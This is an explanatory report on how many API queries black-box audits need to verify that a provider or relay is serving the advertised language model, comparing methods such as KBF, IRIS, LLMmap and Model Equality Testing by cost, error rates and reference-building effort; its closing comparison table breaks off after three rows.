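# Query Budgets in Black-Box Audits of AI Systems: Reference Costs, Verification Costs and Detection by Providers

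## What a black-box audit is and what its queries pay for

In a black-box audit of an AI system, the auditor sends prompts, reads the replies, and draws a conclusion about the system without inspecting its internals. Most of the audits discussed here concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Companies sell access to these models through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends a prompt to an address and specifies a model, and the customer pays according to the length of the prompt and the reply. An endpoint is one such service offered under one advertised model name, and the provider is whoever operates it. The provider may be the model's developer, a company that hosts other people's models, or a relay, which is an intermediary that forwards requests and controls which model answers them.

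The customer sees a model name and a price but cannot directly confirm that the named model produced the reply. An auditor can check only by sending queries. Each query uses tokens and costs money, so the auditor has to set a query budget, meaning the number of calls for each phase of the audit, with their token use and cost.

### What shows through an API

Every language-model API returns text. Some also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each token (a word or a piece of one). *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven API services in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the twenty most likely tokens, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. Providers can also withdraw such access. Several large providers removed or restricted a setting that biases individual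 tokens after researchers showed that they could use it to help rebuild a model's full output distribution.

An auditor can also time the replies and count their tokens, but cannot see the rest of the system. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) assumes an auditor with no access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), its training data, the code that runs it, or the logs of where each request went.

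Auditors cannot avoid this by running the genuine model themselves and comparing outputs word for word. Outsiders do not have the weights of proprietary models, and the method fails even for open ones. Cai and colleagues set Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable token and so should give the same output every time. They sent 100 prompts to various API services and to their own copies, and the outputs never matched exactly. They attribute this to non-deterministic arithmetic on graphics processors and differences in the providers' software. An audit therefore has to compare patterns over many replies, which is why it needs a query budget.

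### Identity and properties

An identity audit tests whether the advertised model is the one answering. A property audit tests whether the system behaves acceptably, whichever model is answering. It might check whether a lending model approves two groups of applicants at the same rate, or whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. In a property audit, the auditor compares the replies with a standard, but an identity audit compares them with the genuine model's replies, so the auditor must first obtain a record of how that model answers, called the reference.

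One kind of audit may not be a safe substitute for the other, as results in *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) show. The study tested three unofficial resellers with benchmarks and with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of prompts and looks for the nearest match in a database of known models. At all three resellers, the endpoint sold as Gemini-2.5-flash had the right fingerprint, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, was about 37%, compared with 83.82% at Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers ran the real model but cut its reasoning short to save money.

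In the opposite case, two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2.22 to 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition benchmark. That gap is much smaller than expected if a nine-billion-parameter model had replaced GPT-5. Either something stronger than GLM-4-9B answered the mathematics questions, or the fingerprint match was wrong.

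### One identity audit from start to finish

Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting (KBF), a method from Fang and colleagues, asks ordinary questions about facts at the edge of what a model has learned. The model answers these questions the same way every time, right or wrong, and other models tend to answer differently. A probe is a prompt that an auditor chooses because models answer it differently.

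In the first phase, enrollment, the auditor builds the reference. The auditor asks the official endpoint to propose obscure numerical facts in fifteen domains, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, then repeats each question under varied settings and keeps only those whose answers stay stable. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this left 224 probes. The auditor then runs the whole set against the official endpoint once more to measure how often the genuine model's answers differ from the stored ones. Three of the 224 differed, or 1.3%. Because three is too few to estimate the rate precisely, Fang and colleagues use a 99% upper confidence bound, which is about 4.4% here.

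To verify the suspect endpoint, the auditor sends it the same probes, counts the mismatched answers, and calculates how likely an endpoint with a true mismatch rate of 4.4% would be to produce at least that many by chance. If the probability is below 5%, the auditor flags the endpoint. With 224 usable answers, the threshold is 16 mismatches, or about 7%. In their field audit of relays, Fang and colleagues flagged one relay's Claude Sonnet 4.6 endpoint, which had a mismatch rate of 13.4%. Another relay had a rate of 5.4% and passed. A pass means only that the mismatches were too few to exceed the noise of the reference.

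Cai and colleagues define an honest provider as one whose replies follow exactly the same probability distribution as the genuine model's. Fang and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires only that the endpoint differ from the official endpoint no more than the official endpoint differs from itself. Given the greedy-decoding result, an auditor can use only the looser definition.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, an audit that asks models for random numbers and examines the biases in their answers. Like KBF, IRIS has two phases, which the paper calls audit-plan construction and audit execution. The auditor fixes the number of verification queries before sending the first one to the suspect endpoint.

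### False-positive rate and power

An audit can go wrong in two ways. The false-positive rate is the probability that it flags an honest endpoint. Power is the probability that it flags an endpoint that does deviate. (Some papers give the miss probability, which is one minus the power.)

Zhang and colleagues measured both error rates for LLMmap on their own small testbed, where they knew that three endpoints served the claimed model and three secretly served another. The false-positive rate was 3% and the miss rate 5%, so the power was 95%. Suppose an auditor with these error rates examines 1,000 endpoints, of which 900 are honest and 100 are not. The auditor will flag about 27 of the honest endpoints and 95 of the others. About 22% of the 122 flagged endpoints will therefore be honest, even though the test's false-positive rate is only 3%.

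These rates also depend on how the auditor runs the test. Fang and colleagues ran LLMmap with eight queries per endpoint on 16 genuine endpoints and got five false alarms, a rate of 31%. This figure calls for some caution because they were testing their own adaptation of a competitor to their method. Still, the tenfold difference for the same tool suggests that it is risky to carry an error rate from one study into another.

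### Calls, tokens and money

An audit with a budget of "a few hundred queries" may repeat a few prompts many times or ask many different questions once each. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) uses five probes and 250 requests per audit. It sends each probe fifty times on average because its evidence is the distribution of replies to a single prompt. Fang and colleagues ask hundreds of different questions once each, with up to ten in a request. Their 224 probes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fit into fewer than forty calls, unless some need repeating.

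Tokens measure the length of the text a model reads and writes, and their number is only loosely related to the number of probes or calls. The cost of a given number of tokens depends on the provider's prices. In a separate run in May 2026, Fang and colleagues enrolled six flagship models using 3,696 probes and 1,936,012 tokens, at a total cost of $7.07. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 346,316 tokens and cost $2.17, while Gemini 3 Flash took 348,041 tokens and cost $0.44. Providers also tend to charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. In September 2026, the list price for GPT-6 Astra was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so probes with one-number answers help keep costs down. A complete verification of that model cost about $0.67.

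Rate limits, which cap how much a customer may send in a given time, often restrict an audit more than money does. Cai and colleagues point out that these limits, as well as cost, keep auditors from repeating their tests as often as they would like.

### What may be going on at the provider

When an endpoint fails to match its reference, the auditor knows that something differs but not yet why. Even an honest provider, which serves the advertised model, returns replies that vary from run to run.

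A difference can also arise without intent to deceive. Someone may misconfigure a router, a host under heavy load may shift requests to a less busy variant of the model (a case Cai and colleagues mention), or a developer may update the model without changing its name. Over nine weeks in spring 2026, Fang and colleagues found that the share of stored answers Qwen3.5-397B-A17B failed to reproduce rose from 1.7% to 7.8%, and they found the same shift at the official API. Some providers announce a switch. According to 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, when a request to Anthropic's Fable 5 model trips a filter for sensitive content, Anthropic passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notifies the user.

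A provider can also cut costs by substitution, serving a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one. It can do this on every request (full substitution) or on only a fraction of them (partial substitution). One reseller in the study by Zhang and colleagues charged 1.09 times the official rate for GPT-4o-mini, but its replies matched the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A subtler way to save money is quantization, in which the provider keeps the right model but stores its weights at lower numerical precision.

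Finally, a provider that substitutes another model may try to detect audits, for instance by comparing incoming prompts with known test questions, and send only suspected audit queries to the genuine model.

### How often endpoints fail

The most widely cited count comes from *Real Money, Fake Models*. Zhang and colleagues studied what they call shadow APIs, relays that use their own credentials to sell access to well-known models, do not disclose where requests go, and serve regions where the developers do not sell. They found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited eight models at each of three of the services, 24 endpoints in total. LLMmap identified a model other than the advertised one at 11 endpoints, the 45.83% that the paper reports as failing fingerprint verification. At three more (12.5%), the tool identified the right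 model, but the replies were more than 1.25 times as far from the stored fingerprint as the official endpoint's replies.

The denominator is thus 24 endpoints, eight models at each of three resellers. The resellers failed on five, two and four models respectively. Zhang and colleagues do not extend the result to the other 14 services, and they say a mismatch does not establish the operator's intent.

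How far to trust the 11 cases depends on the false-positive rate. The same procedure correctly identified all eight official endpoints, and at the testbed's rate of 3%, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average. At the 31% that Fang and colleagues measured, they would produce seven or eight. In six of the 11 cases LLMmap identified a weaker model, although two of those six are the GPT-5 endpoints whose mathematics scores hardly fell. In the other five it identified a close relative of the advertised model. Two of these relatives were larger than the advertised model (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini), and a provider would be unlikely to substitute a larger model to save money. There are therefore probably fewer than 11 clear downgrades.

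Zhang and colleagues also ran Model Equality Testing, a statistical test of whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. It found a significant difference from the official API in 40 of 66 comparisons, which means many of these endpoints did behave differently, whatever the cause.

Fang and colleagues found a lower share using a different method and different relays. They flagged 12 of 42 endpoints on eleven platforms. Ten of the 12 were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the sample, as one would expect if cost is the motive. Between a quarter and a half of the endpoints in these two studies failed, but neither sample was random, and nobody knows the rate for the market as a whole.

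### The cost of checking more than once

An endpoint that passes today may serve something else next week. For that reason Zhang and colleagues advise researchers who must use a shadow API to repeat a few probes daily, or every few thousand requests. The auditor pays for the reference once and for verification every time:

total cost = enrollment cost + number of checks × cost per check

The identity holds in calls, tokens or money, as long as every term uses the same unit. For Claude Opus 4.6, Fang and colleagues report $2.06 for enrollment and $0.24 per check. (The two figures come from different months and slightly different probe sets, so the totals here are illustrative.) Enrollment plus one check costs $2.30, of which enrollment is 90%. By the ninth check, the auditor has spent more on verification than on enrollment. Enrollment plus a year of daily checks costs $89.66, of which enrollment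 is about 2%.

The reference is usable only while the genuine model stays the same. When the developer changes the model, the auditor has to enroll it again and repeat the queries counted in the first term. Auditors can also share those queries. Zhang, Zhang and Qin suggest that an audit service refresh its references in the background, so that each customer's request triggers only the verification.

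In an audit of a relay, the enrollment queries go to the official endpoint, so the relay's operator need not see them, but the verification queries go directly to the operator. In The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026), researchers at the security company Okta describe a service that resells access to Anthropic's models at 5 to 15% of the official price. They note that the operator of such a gateway sees every prompt in full because it has to forward the prompt to a model. The operator can therefore keep each verification query and compare it with earlier ones.

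## How many queries one verification needs

The more queries a verification needs, the more each repeated check costs and the more of the audit the operator sees. Full substitution is the easiest case to calculate because all the replies come from a single source, and the auditor only has to decide whether that source is the genuine model. Published methods need from about eight to several hundred calls.

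### Why the error falls exponentially

Suppose an auditor asks a model to pick either 3 or 7. The genuine model picks 7 in 80% of calls, and a cheaper model picks 3 in 80% of calls. If the auditor makes one call and takes a 7 to mean the genuine model and a 3 to mean the cheaper one, the verdict will be wrong 20% of the time. If the auditor instead goes by the majority of several replies and tosses a coin to break ties, the error rate falls to about 2% with ten calls and about 0.16% with twenty. The verdict can be wrong only if at least half of the replies are the model's less likely answer. Because the calls are independent, their probabilities multiply, so in the long run each extra call shrinks the error rate by a constant factor.

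Chernoff information measures how fast the error can fall. If two models' replies to a prompt follow the distributions P and R, it is

C(P, R) = −min ln Σ P(y)^(1−λ) · R(y)^λ

where the sum runs over all possible replies y, and the minimum is over values of λ between 0 and 1. The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. It equals 1 when the models answer identically, which makes C zero, and it approaches 0 as they have fewer replies in common, which makes C large. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two models, and the formula uses the weighting that gives the smallest overlap. With the best possible test, the error after m calls falls roughly as e^(−C·m).

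In the example, the overlap is smallest at λ = ½, where it equals 0.8. C is therefore 0.22, and after many calls, each additional call multiplies the error by about 0.8. If one model picked 7 in 55% of calls and the other in 45%, C would be only 0.005, and the auditor would need about 44 times as many calls to reach the same error.

### Why one long reply does not replace many calls

Zhang and colleagues show that in IRIS, the audit that uses random numbers, m independent calls carry exactly m times the Chernoff information of one call. Information need not grow in proportion to the length of a reply, because each token depends on the tokens before it. A hundred random digits in one reply are therefore not a hundred independent tests, and if the opening digits largely determine the rest, the later ones mostly repeat the same evidence. A longer reply cannot reduce the information available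 to a perfect test, but it may add little, and a practical test may miss what it adds. Across 17 commercial and open models, Zhang and colleagues found no stable relationship between the requested length and the accuracy of the audit.

Very short replies carry little information, and a single coin flip carries at most one bit. In one test, 48 coin flips were not enough to reliably separate six related Qwen3 models, while some short random sequences did so in one call.

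Repeated calls also help only if the replies can vary. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature zero, a model ideally gives the same reply every time, so repeating the question adds no information. An auditor who cannot raise the temperature has to ask different questions, as Fang and colleagues do with their obscure facts.

### Setting the budget before the audit: IRIS

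The auditor does not know the error rate for a given pair of models in advance. IRIS estimates it from a small pilot on endpoints whose models the auditor knows.

The auditor starts by asking the genuine model and a set of candidate substitutes for coin flips, single digits, numbers in a range, or short sequences. A program converts each reply into 179 numerical features, such as how often each symbol appears and how long its runs are. A classifier learns from these features which model wrote which reply. The score of a reply y is then

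s(y) = −ln(probability the classifier gives to the genuine model, having seen y)

A reply scores 0.1 if the classifier gives a 90% probability that it came from the genuine model, and 4.6 if that probability is 1%. During the audit, the auditor averages the score over all calls and flags the endpoint if the average exceeds a threshold. The auditor sets this threshold using batches of the genuine model's replies, so that at most a small chosen share of the batches, such as 5%, have an average above it.

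The pilot uses batches of one to four calls. For each batch size, the auditor measures the ranking error, which is how often a batch from the genuine model scores higher than a batch from the substitute (ties count as half). Because this error falls exponentially, its logarithm falls along a straight line as the number of calls grows. The auditor fits that line, with intercept a and slope I, and extends it to the target error δ:

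m = (a − ln δ) / I, rounded up

If a = ln 0.5, which corresponds to guessing at random when there are no calls, and the target is δ = 0.01, the numerator is −0.69 + 4.61 = 3.91. The auditor then needs 8 calls when I = 0.5 and 79 when I = 0.05. Tightening the target tenfold, to 0.001, raises these budgets only to 13 and 125. A close resemblance between the models therefore increases the number of calls far more than a strict target does.

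Four calls are little data for a forecast, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the extrapolation is mildly optimistic. IRIS therefore uses a cautious upper bound for a and a cautious lower bound for I, and it adopts the budget of the hardest candidate on the list. On held-out data with larger batches, the fitted line predicted the ranking error to within a factor of about 1.2 in the median case. The formula does not guarantee a 1% miss rate, because it concerns how two batches rank against each other, whereas the audit compares one batch with a fixed threshold. Zhang and colleagues describe the slope as a measure of difficulty and not as a certificate.

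The pilot helps by moving calls from easy pairs to hard ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this on six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using requests for a single digit. With an average of about nine calls per pair, the pilot-based budgets met the reliability target on 87% of pairs, compared with 73% when every pair received the same number of calls. This testbed has only 30 ordered pairs, so the gain is about four pairs. On the 17 commercial and open models, eight calls, each asking for eight digits, reduced the ranking error to about 1%.

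### Comparing two samples of text: Model Equality Testing

An auditor can check whether the service has changed on ordinary writing tasks by comparing whole passages of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing*.

In their main experiments, the auditor takes 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asks the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens. The auditor collects an average of ten continuations per fragment from the suspect endpoint and as many from the reference, or about 250 from each. The next step is to compare continuations of the same fragment in pairs and count the positions at which they have the same token (or the same character, if the API returns only text). This count is the similarity of the pair. The test statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages:

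distance = similarity within the reference sample + similarity within the suspect sample − 2 × similarity between the samples

If both samples come from the same model, a continuation resembles those in the other sample as much as those in its own, and the distance is close to zero. The auditor can estimate how large a distance chance alone produces by drawing both samples from the reference many times and recalculating the distance each time. Alternatively, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the existing continuations between the two samples, which requires no new queries. The auditor flags the endpoint if the observed distance is larger than 95% of these chance distances.

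With 250 calls, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of the same model. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider builds into its text so that it can recognise the text later.) Replacement with a different model was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues compared 13 models with one another, and the test had 100% power for every swap except those within the Llama family. It detected a swap between Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B only 75% of the time. A provider that wants to save money without attracting attention might well make this kind of swap, replacing a large model with a smaller one from the same family.

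Gao and colleagues then applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies serving four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted the reference at either full or half numerical precision, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed, eight on the Wikipedia task and three more on coding and chat prompts, which they tried only on the two smaller models. The choice of prompts can therefore matter as much as the number of calls. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

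The 11 failures show that the endpoints' output differed from that of the published weights, but not that a provider had swapped the model. Some of the differences were large, however. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

### One call per prompt: the rank-based uniformity test

Model Equality Testing needs several replies to each prompt because it measures how similar the suspect API's replies are to one another. An auditor with a copy of the genuine model can avoid sending the API the same prompt repeatedly by generating the repeated replies locally. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 real user prompts to the API once each and generate 100 replies to each prompt on their own machine.

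The test then works as follows:

1. The auditor scores every reply with the local model. At each token, the local model ranks all possible next tokens by probability, and the auditor notes the rank of the token that actually appears. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so it is low for predictable text and high for surprising text.
2. For each prompt, the auditor finds where the API's reply falls among the 100 local scores, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and breaks ties at random.
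3. If the API serves the genuine model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so the 100 fractions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute makes them bunch up.
4. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the sorted fractions depart from an even spread. The auditor flags the endpoint if an honest one would produce so large a departure less than 5% of the time.

The test makes only 100 calls to the suspect endpoint, but the auditor needs the genuine model's weights to generate the replies and rank the tokens, so nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run it on Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

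Zhu and colleagues compared their test with Model Equality Testing at 100 calls each. They varied the share of requests sent to a substitute model from none to all and averaged the power over that range, so their figures understate the power against full substitution. Their test generally did better when a different model replaced the genuine one. Against 4-bit quantization, it averaged 0.64 for a Llama model and 0.39 for a Gemma model. Against 8-bit quantization of the Gemma and Mistral models, it averaged about 0.05, the rate at which it flags endpoints serving the genuine model, so 100 calls were practically useless for detecting this mild loss of precision.

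On live services, the power was 0.96 and 0.99 for two companies' versions of Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.09 for a control on another local machine. Model Equality Testing gave similar results but also flagged a Mistral endpoint whose API dropped the space at the start of each reply. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the apparent difference largely disappeared.

### Audits with one-word answers

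One-word answers can be enough if an auditor only needs to tell one model from another. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tested 165 models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosting companies. He used ten tasks, such as naming a random number, a favourite colour or an animal, or flipping a coin, in four languages, for a total of 40 probe cells. He ran each cell 30 times on each model at temperature 1, or 15 times if the model was among the most expensive.

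The models favored particular answers. When Bruckner asked for a number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and Qwen3-Max chose 42 every time. He records how often each answer occurs in each cell and compares two such distributions by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The auditor averages the divergence over the cells and accepts the endpoint's claim if the average is below a threshold.

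A stricter threshold rejects more honest endpoints but accepts fewer substitutes. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of honest endpoints rejected equals the share of substitutes accepted. To estimate it, Bruckner split each model's answers in half. Comparing the two halves of each model's answers gave 165 genuine trials, and comparing halves from different models gave 27,060 impostor trials. With all 40 cells, the equal error rate was 7.3%. The table shows how it changes with fewer cells, at 15 answers per cell.

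| Probe cells | Calls | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Most of the improvement comes in the first hundred or so calls. After that, making five times as many calls removes only about a third of the remaining error, a much slower decline than exponential decay. This is probably because exponential decay applies to one pair of models at a time, while these figures pool thousands of pairs under a single threshold. Once the easily distinguished pairs produce almost no errors, most of the remaining errors come from pairs of closely related models.

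An equal error rate of 7.3% is also too high to support an accusation. With the 900 honest and 100 dishonest endpoints in the earlier example, the test would flag about 66 honest and 93 dishonest ones, so about 41% of the flagged endpoints would be honest. But 240 calls cost a few cents at most, so the method is a cheap way to choose endpoints for a closer look.

Bruckner also considered whether a provider might store its first reply and resend it whenever the same question arrives, in which case repeated calls would not be independent. Stored replies would be identical and come back unusually fast, and he found no such pattern in about 326,000 replies.

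In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) used forty answers to English questions such as "Name a smell" to identify which of 94 known models had given them. The exact model was identified 92.5% of the time, where guessing would succeed 1.1% of the time. Parikh first estimated the probability of each answer under each model by counting how often the model gave it, with a small constant to keep answers the model had never given from having zero probability. For a new set of answers, Parikh added up the logarithms of these probabilities under each model and picked the model with the highest total.

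Different questions were more useful than repeats, especially when the budget was small:

| Total answers | Every question asked once | Half as many questions, asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5% | 41.5% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 68.0% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 90.7% |

Choosing the questions well also reduces the number of calls needed. With two answers per question, ten questions that Parikh selected to separate the models gave 81% accuracy, against 67.5% for ten random ones. The scoring rule made a larger difference. In a comparison on 66 of his questions, forty answers gave 92% accuracy with his method and 65% with the Jensen–Shannon distance. One or two answers per question are too few to estimate a distribution, but a single rare answer can still be strong evidence for one model.

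Parikh's method identifies a model but does not test a claim at a fixed false-positive rate. It always names one of the 94 models, so it matches an unfamiliar model to the most similar one. In October 2026 he applied it to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, asking each endpoint 96 questions, four times per question. The audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20, or about 7.5 cents per endpoint. The method identified 92 of the endpoints as the advertised model.

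Only one of the other four was a clear substitution. An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick matched Gemma 4 31B, while Maverick came 91st of the 94 candidates. The endpoint also called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and its billed token counts matched Gemma 4's tokenizer. The provider replied that it served Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Parikh thinks another was probably the right model with its reasoning turned off, and leaves the other two unresolved.

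The relay test by Miao also relies on short answers but ends with a p-value, the probability that an honest endpoint would differ from the reference at least this much. Its five probes, three in English and two in Chinese, ask the model to choose from a fixed set of options, and each receives 50 replies. For each probe, a chi-squared test compares how often the suspect and the reference chose each option. (The stored reference is much larger, at 5,000 calls.) The Cauchy combination test then merges the five p-values into one:

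T = average of tan[π(½ − p)] over the five probes

combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

The tangent becomes very large when p is close to zero, so one revealing probe can outweigh four uninformative ones. If one probe gives p = 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is about 0.0005. A plain average of the five would be about 0.4, too high to alert the auditor to a problem.

Miao tried all 240 ordered pairs of 16 current models. The hardest case was Tencent's hy3 answering in place of GLM-5.3, where the mean p-value was about 0.005. Miao also varied the budget for four of the claimed models. With ten replies per probe, or 50 calls, the test was almost always correct for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and was correct 97.8% of the time for DeepSeek Flash and 91.5% of the time for GLM-5.3. With 250 calls, accuracy exceeded 99.5% for all four, at a cost of $0.003 to $0.048 per audit.

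The 99.5% figure is an average over 15 substitutes and one honest endpoint, so the test must have caught nearly all the substitutes. But a test that caught every substitute and flagged the honest endpoint 5% of the time would score 99.7%, and a score of 99.5% is consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 8%. The results also apply only when the endpoint uses the same settings as the reference, because a changed system prompt alone can cause a rejection.

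### Choosing a number

The difference between eight calls and 250 depends more on what the auditor wants to detect than on the statistics. Zhang and colleagues ran Model Equality Testing on random 16-bit strings from the Qwen3 models. With eight calls, the test's distance ranked genuine and substitute batches correctly 99.3% of the time. With one call, the test could not work because there was no second reply to compare. Gao and colleagues used 250 calls for a harder task, detecting small changes to the same model in free text.

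The evidence supports a budget of roughly 10 to 50 short calls for detecting a swap between unrelated models, if the auditor has a good reference and well-chosen probes. A budget of 250 leaves room for pairs that are harder to tell apart and gives a p-value the auditor can defend. Even 250 may not be enough for some models, since a test using 250 longer replies still missed a quarter of the swaps between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1. An auditor who suspects a particular downgrade should build a reference for the cheaper model too, measure how many queries it takes to distinguish it from the genuine model, and set the budget accordingly.

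## What the reference costs and how it trades against verification

A budget of 10 to 250 calls covers only the verification. Most methods use more calls to build the reference than to run any one check. The reference calls produce better probes and a more exact record, both of which let the auditor send fewer queries to the suspect endpoint later.

### How KBF builds a reference

For each subject domain in KBF, the method based on obscure facts, Fang and colleagues fix a question template, a range of possible values, and a rule for when two answers agree. Two boiling points agree if they are within 3 °C, and two drug half-lives if they are within 10%, while chromosome counts must be identical. Each request for new facts lists the genuine model's earlier proposals to avoid repeats. The auditor then discards duplicates and impossible values and turns the remaining items into fill-in-the-blank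 questions.

After the genuine model first answers a candidate question, the auditor puts the same question to a small, cheap model (Qwen3.5-9B by default) and drops the question if the two answers agree, because it would do little to expose a cheap substitute. The auditor then repeats only the remaining questions to the genuine model, at a higher temperature, to test whether its answers are stable. In a test on four models, between 378 and 658 of the 1,600 candidate questions for each model passed both filters. The search in a domain ends when two rounds in a row yield no stable questions, provided the domain already has at least five usable ones.

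This waste reduces the number of queries needed for verification. Fang and colleagues removed each filter in turn and ran audits with 100 different sets of 200 questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered in place of GPT-5.4, the auditor detected the substitution with 99 of the 100 sets when using both filters, but with only 49 without the filter that required the genuine model to repeat its answers. When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered in place of Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the comparison with the cheap model reduced detections from 95 to 38. The sets reuse the same stored answers, so these are not 100 independent audits. An auditor who saved money by skipping a filter would probably have to ask more questions in every later check.

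Obscure facts also yield more usable questions. Sixty rounds of proposals on specialist topics gave 351 usable questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while sixty rounds on well-known facts gave 137. The genuine model answered most of the well-known questions consistently, but Qwen3.5-9B consistently gave the same answers.

### Allowing for the genuine model's inconsistency

In the calibration run for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the genuine model contradicted 3 of its 224 stored answers, but another run might easily have produced one or six. An auditor who took 1.3% as the true rate would risk accusing endpoints that serve the genuine model if the calibration run happened to produce unusually few contradictions.

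The 99% bound that Fang and colleagues use to guard against this is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true rate at which a result as low as the observed one would still have a 1% chance of occurring. For 3 mismatches in 224 answers, it is the value of p that solves

Σ C(224, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(224−i) = 0.01

where the sum runs over i = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and C(224, i) is the number of ways to choose which i answers mismatch. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of three or fewer mismatches would be about 34%. At 3% it would be about 9%. At 4.4% the four terms are roughly 0.00004, 0.0004, 0.0022 and 0.0076, which add up to about 0.010, so the bound is about 4.4%. Statistical software gives the same number as the 99th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 221.

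The bound is more than three times the observed rate, which reduces the test's power. If the auditor repeated the calibration run ten times and again found mismatches in 1.3% of answers, or 30 in 2,240, the bound would fall to about 2.0%, and 9 mismatches would be enough to flag an endpoint, instead of 16. The relay that passed the field audit with a mismatch rate of 5.4%, or about 12 in 224, would then have failed. The extra calibration would require no more queries to the suspect endpoint. However, part of the margin also covers harmless differences between hosts, so an auditor who narrows it may need to allow for those differences separately.

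A small and noisy reference can make an audit miss substitutions. For GPT-4.1-nano, Fang and colleagues found only 109 usable questions and a self-mismatch rate of 7.3%, which gives a bound of 15.3%. When flagship models answered in its place, they mismatched on 17% to 21% of the questions, too close to the bound for a reliable verdict. Across all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, the auditor missed 13 substitutions, all with references of 115 questions or fewer. In all 13, a more expensive model replaced a cheaper one, which few providers would have a reason to do. The misses still suggest that small references are risky, although a stronger model is also harder to catch because it knows many of the same facts.

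### What a KBF reference costs

Enrolling six flagship models cost $7.07 and took about 520 tokens per usable probe. For Claude Opus 4.6, enrollment cost $2.06 and yielded 724 probes, or about 0.28 cents each. Verification cost $0.24 and used 681 probes, or about 0.035 cents each. Finding and testing a probe therefore costs roughly eight times as much as using it once. GPT-6 Astra costs $0.67 to verify, so enrolling it would cost about $5 at the same ratio.

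These sums are trivial for a company and small even for a single researcher. But the total cost rises with the number of models, because each KBF reference works for only one model.

### A library for many models: LLMmap

LLMmap, the fingerprinting tool used in the study of resellers, does far more of its work during enrollment. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built its single library, which covers 42 models, using the same eight queries for all of them. They chose the eight from about 50 candidates by searching for the combination that best separated the models. Among other things, the queries ask who created the model, request something harmful, and mix several languages in one sentence.

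They ran each model under 75 configurations, varying the temperature, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and the way the application presents the question. They sent all eight queries to each configuration, for a total of 600 calls per model and 25,200 for the library. They then trained a small neural network, with about eight million trainable parameters, to recognise the model from its eight replies under any configuration.

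After enrollment, one check takes eight calls. The network identified the right model 95.3% of the time on configurations it had not seen. Three queries were enough for about 90%, and accuracy levelled off after eight. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the chosen queries with random everyday instructions, they needed many more queries per check to reach 90%. Searching for good queries during enrollment saves calls in every later check, much as the filters do in KBF.

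Auditors have to update the library as new models are released. They can add a model without retraining the network by sending that model the eight queries, preferably under several configurations, and storing the average of the resulting fingerprints. This takes little effort but is less accurate. In tests, the network correctly identified models it had never trained on 81.2% of the time, compared with 91% for models in its training data.

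Eight queries may also be too few for a task the library was not built for. *Beyond QA Matching (2026)* describes a test in which LLMmap had to trace 22 derived models to their parent models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first in 5 cases and among the top three in 11. An auditor who needs to tell a model from a modified copy would face a similar problem.

The table compares how five methods divide their calls. The figures for IRIS come from the run in which Fang and colleagues compared it with KBF.

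| Method | Reference calls per model | Calls per check | Source of the reference replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 600 | 8 | Local copies and developers' APIs |
| IRIS | 720 | 64 | Fixed hosts on OpenRouter |
| Miao's relay test | 5,000 | 250 | Mostly official APIs |
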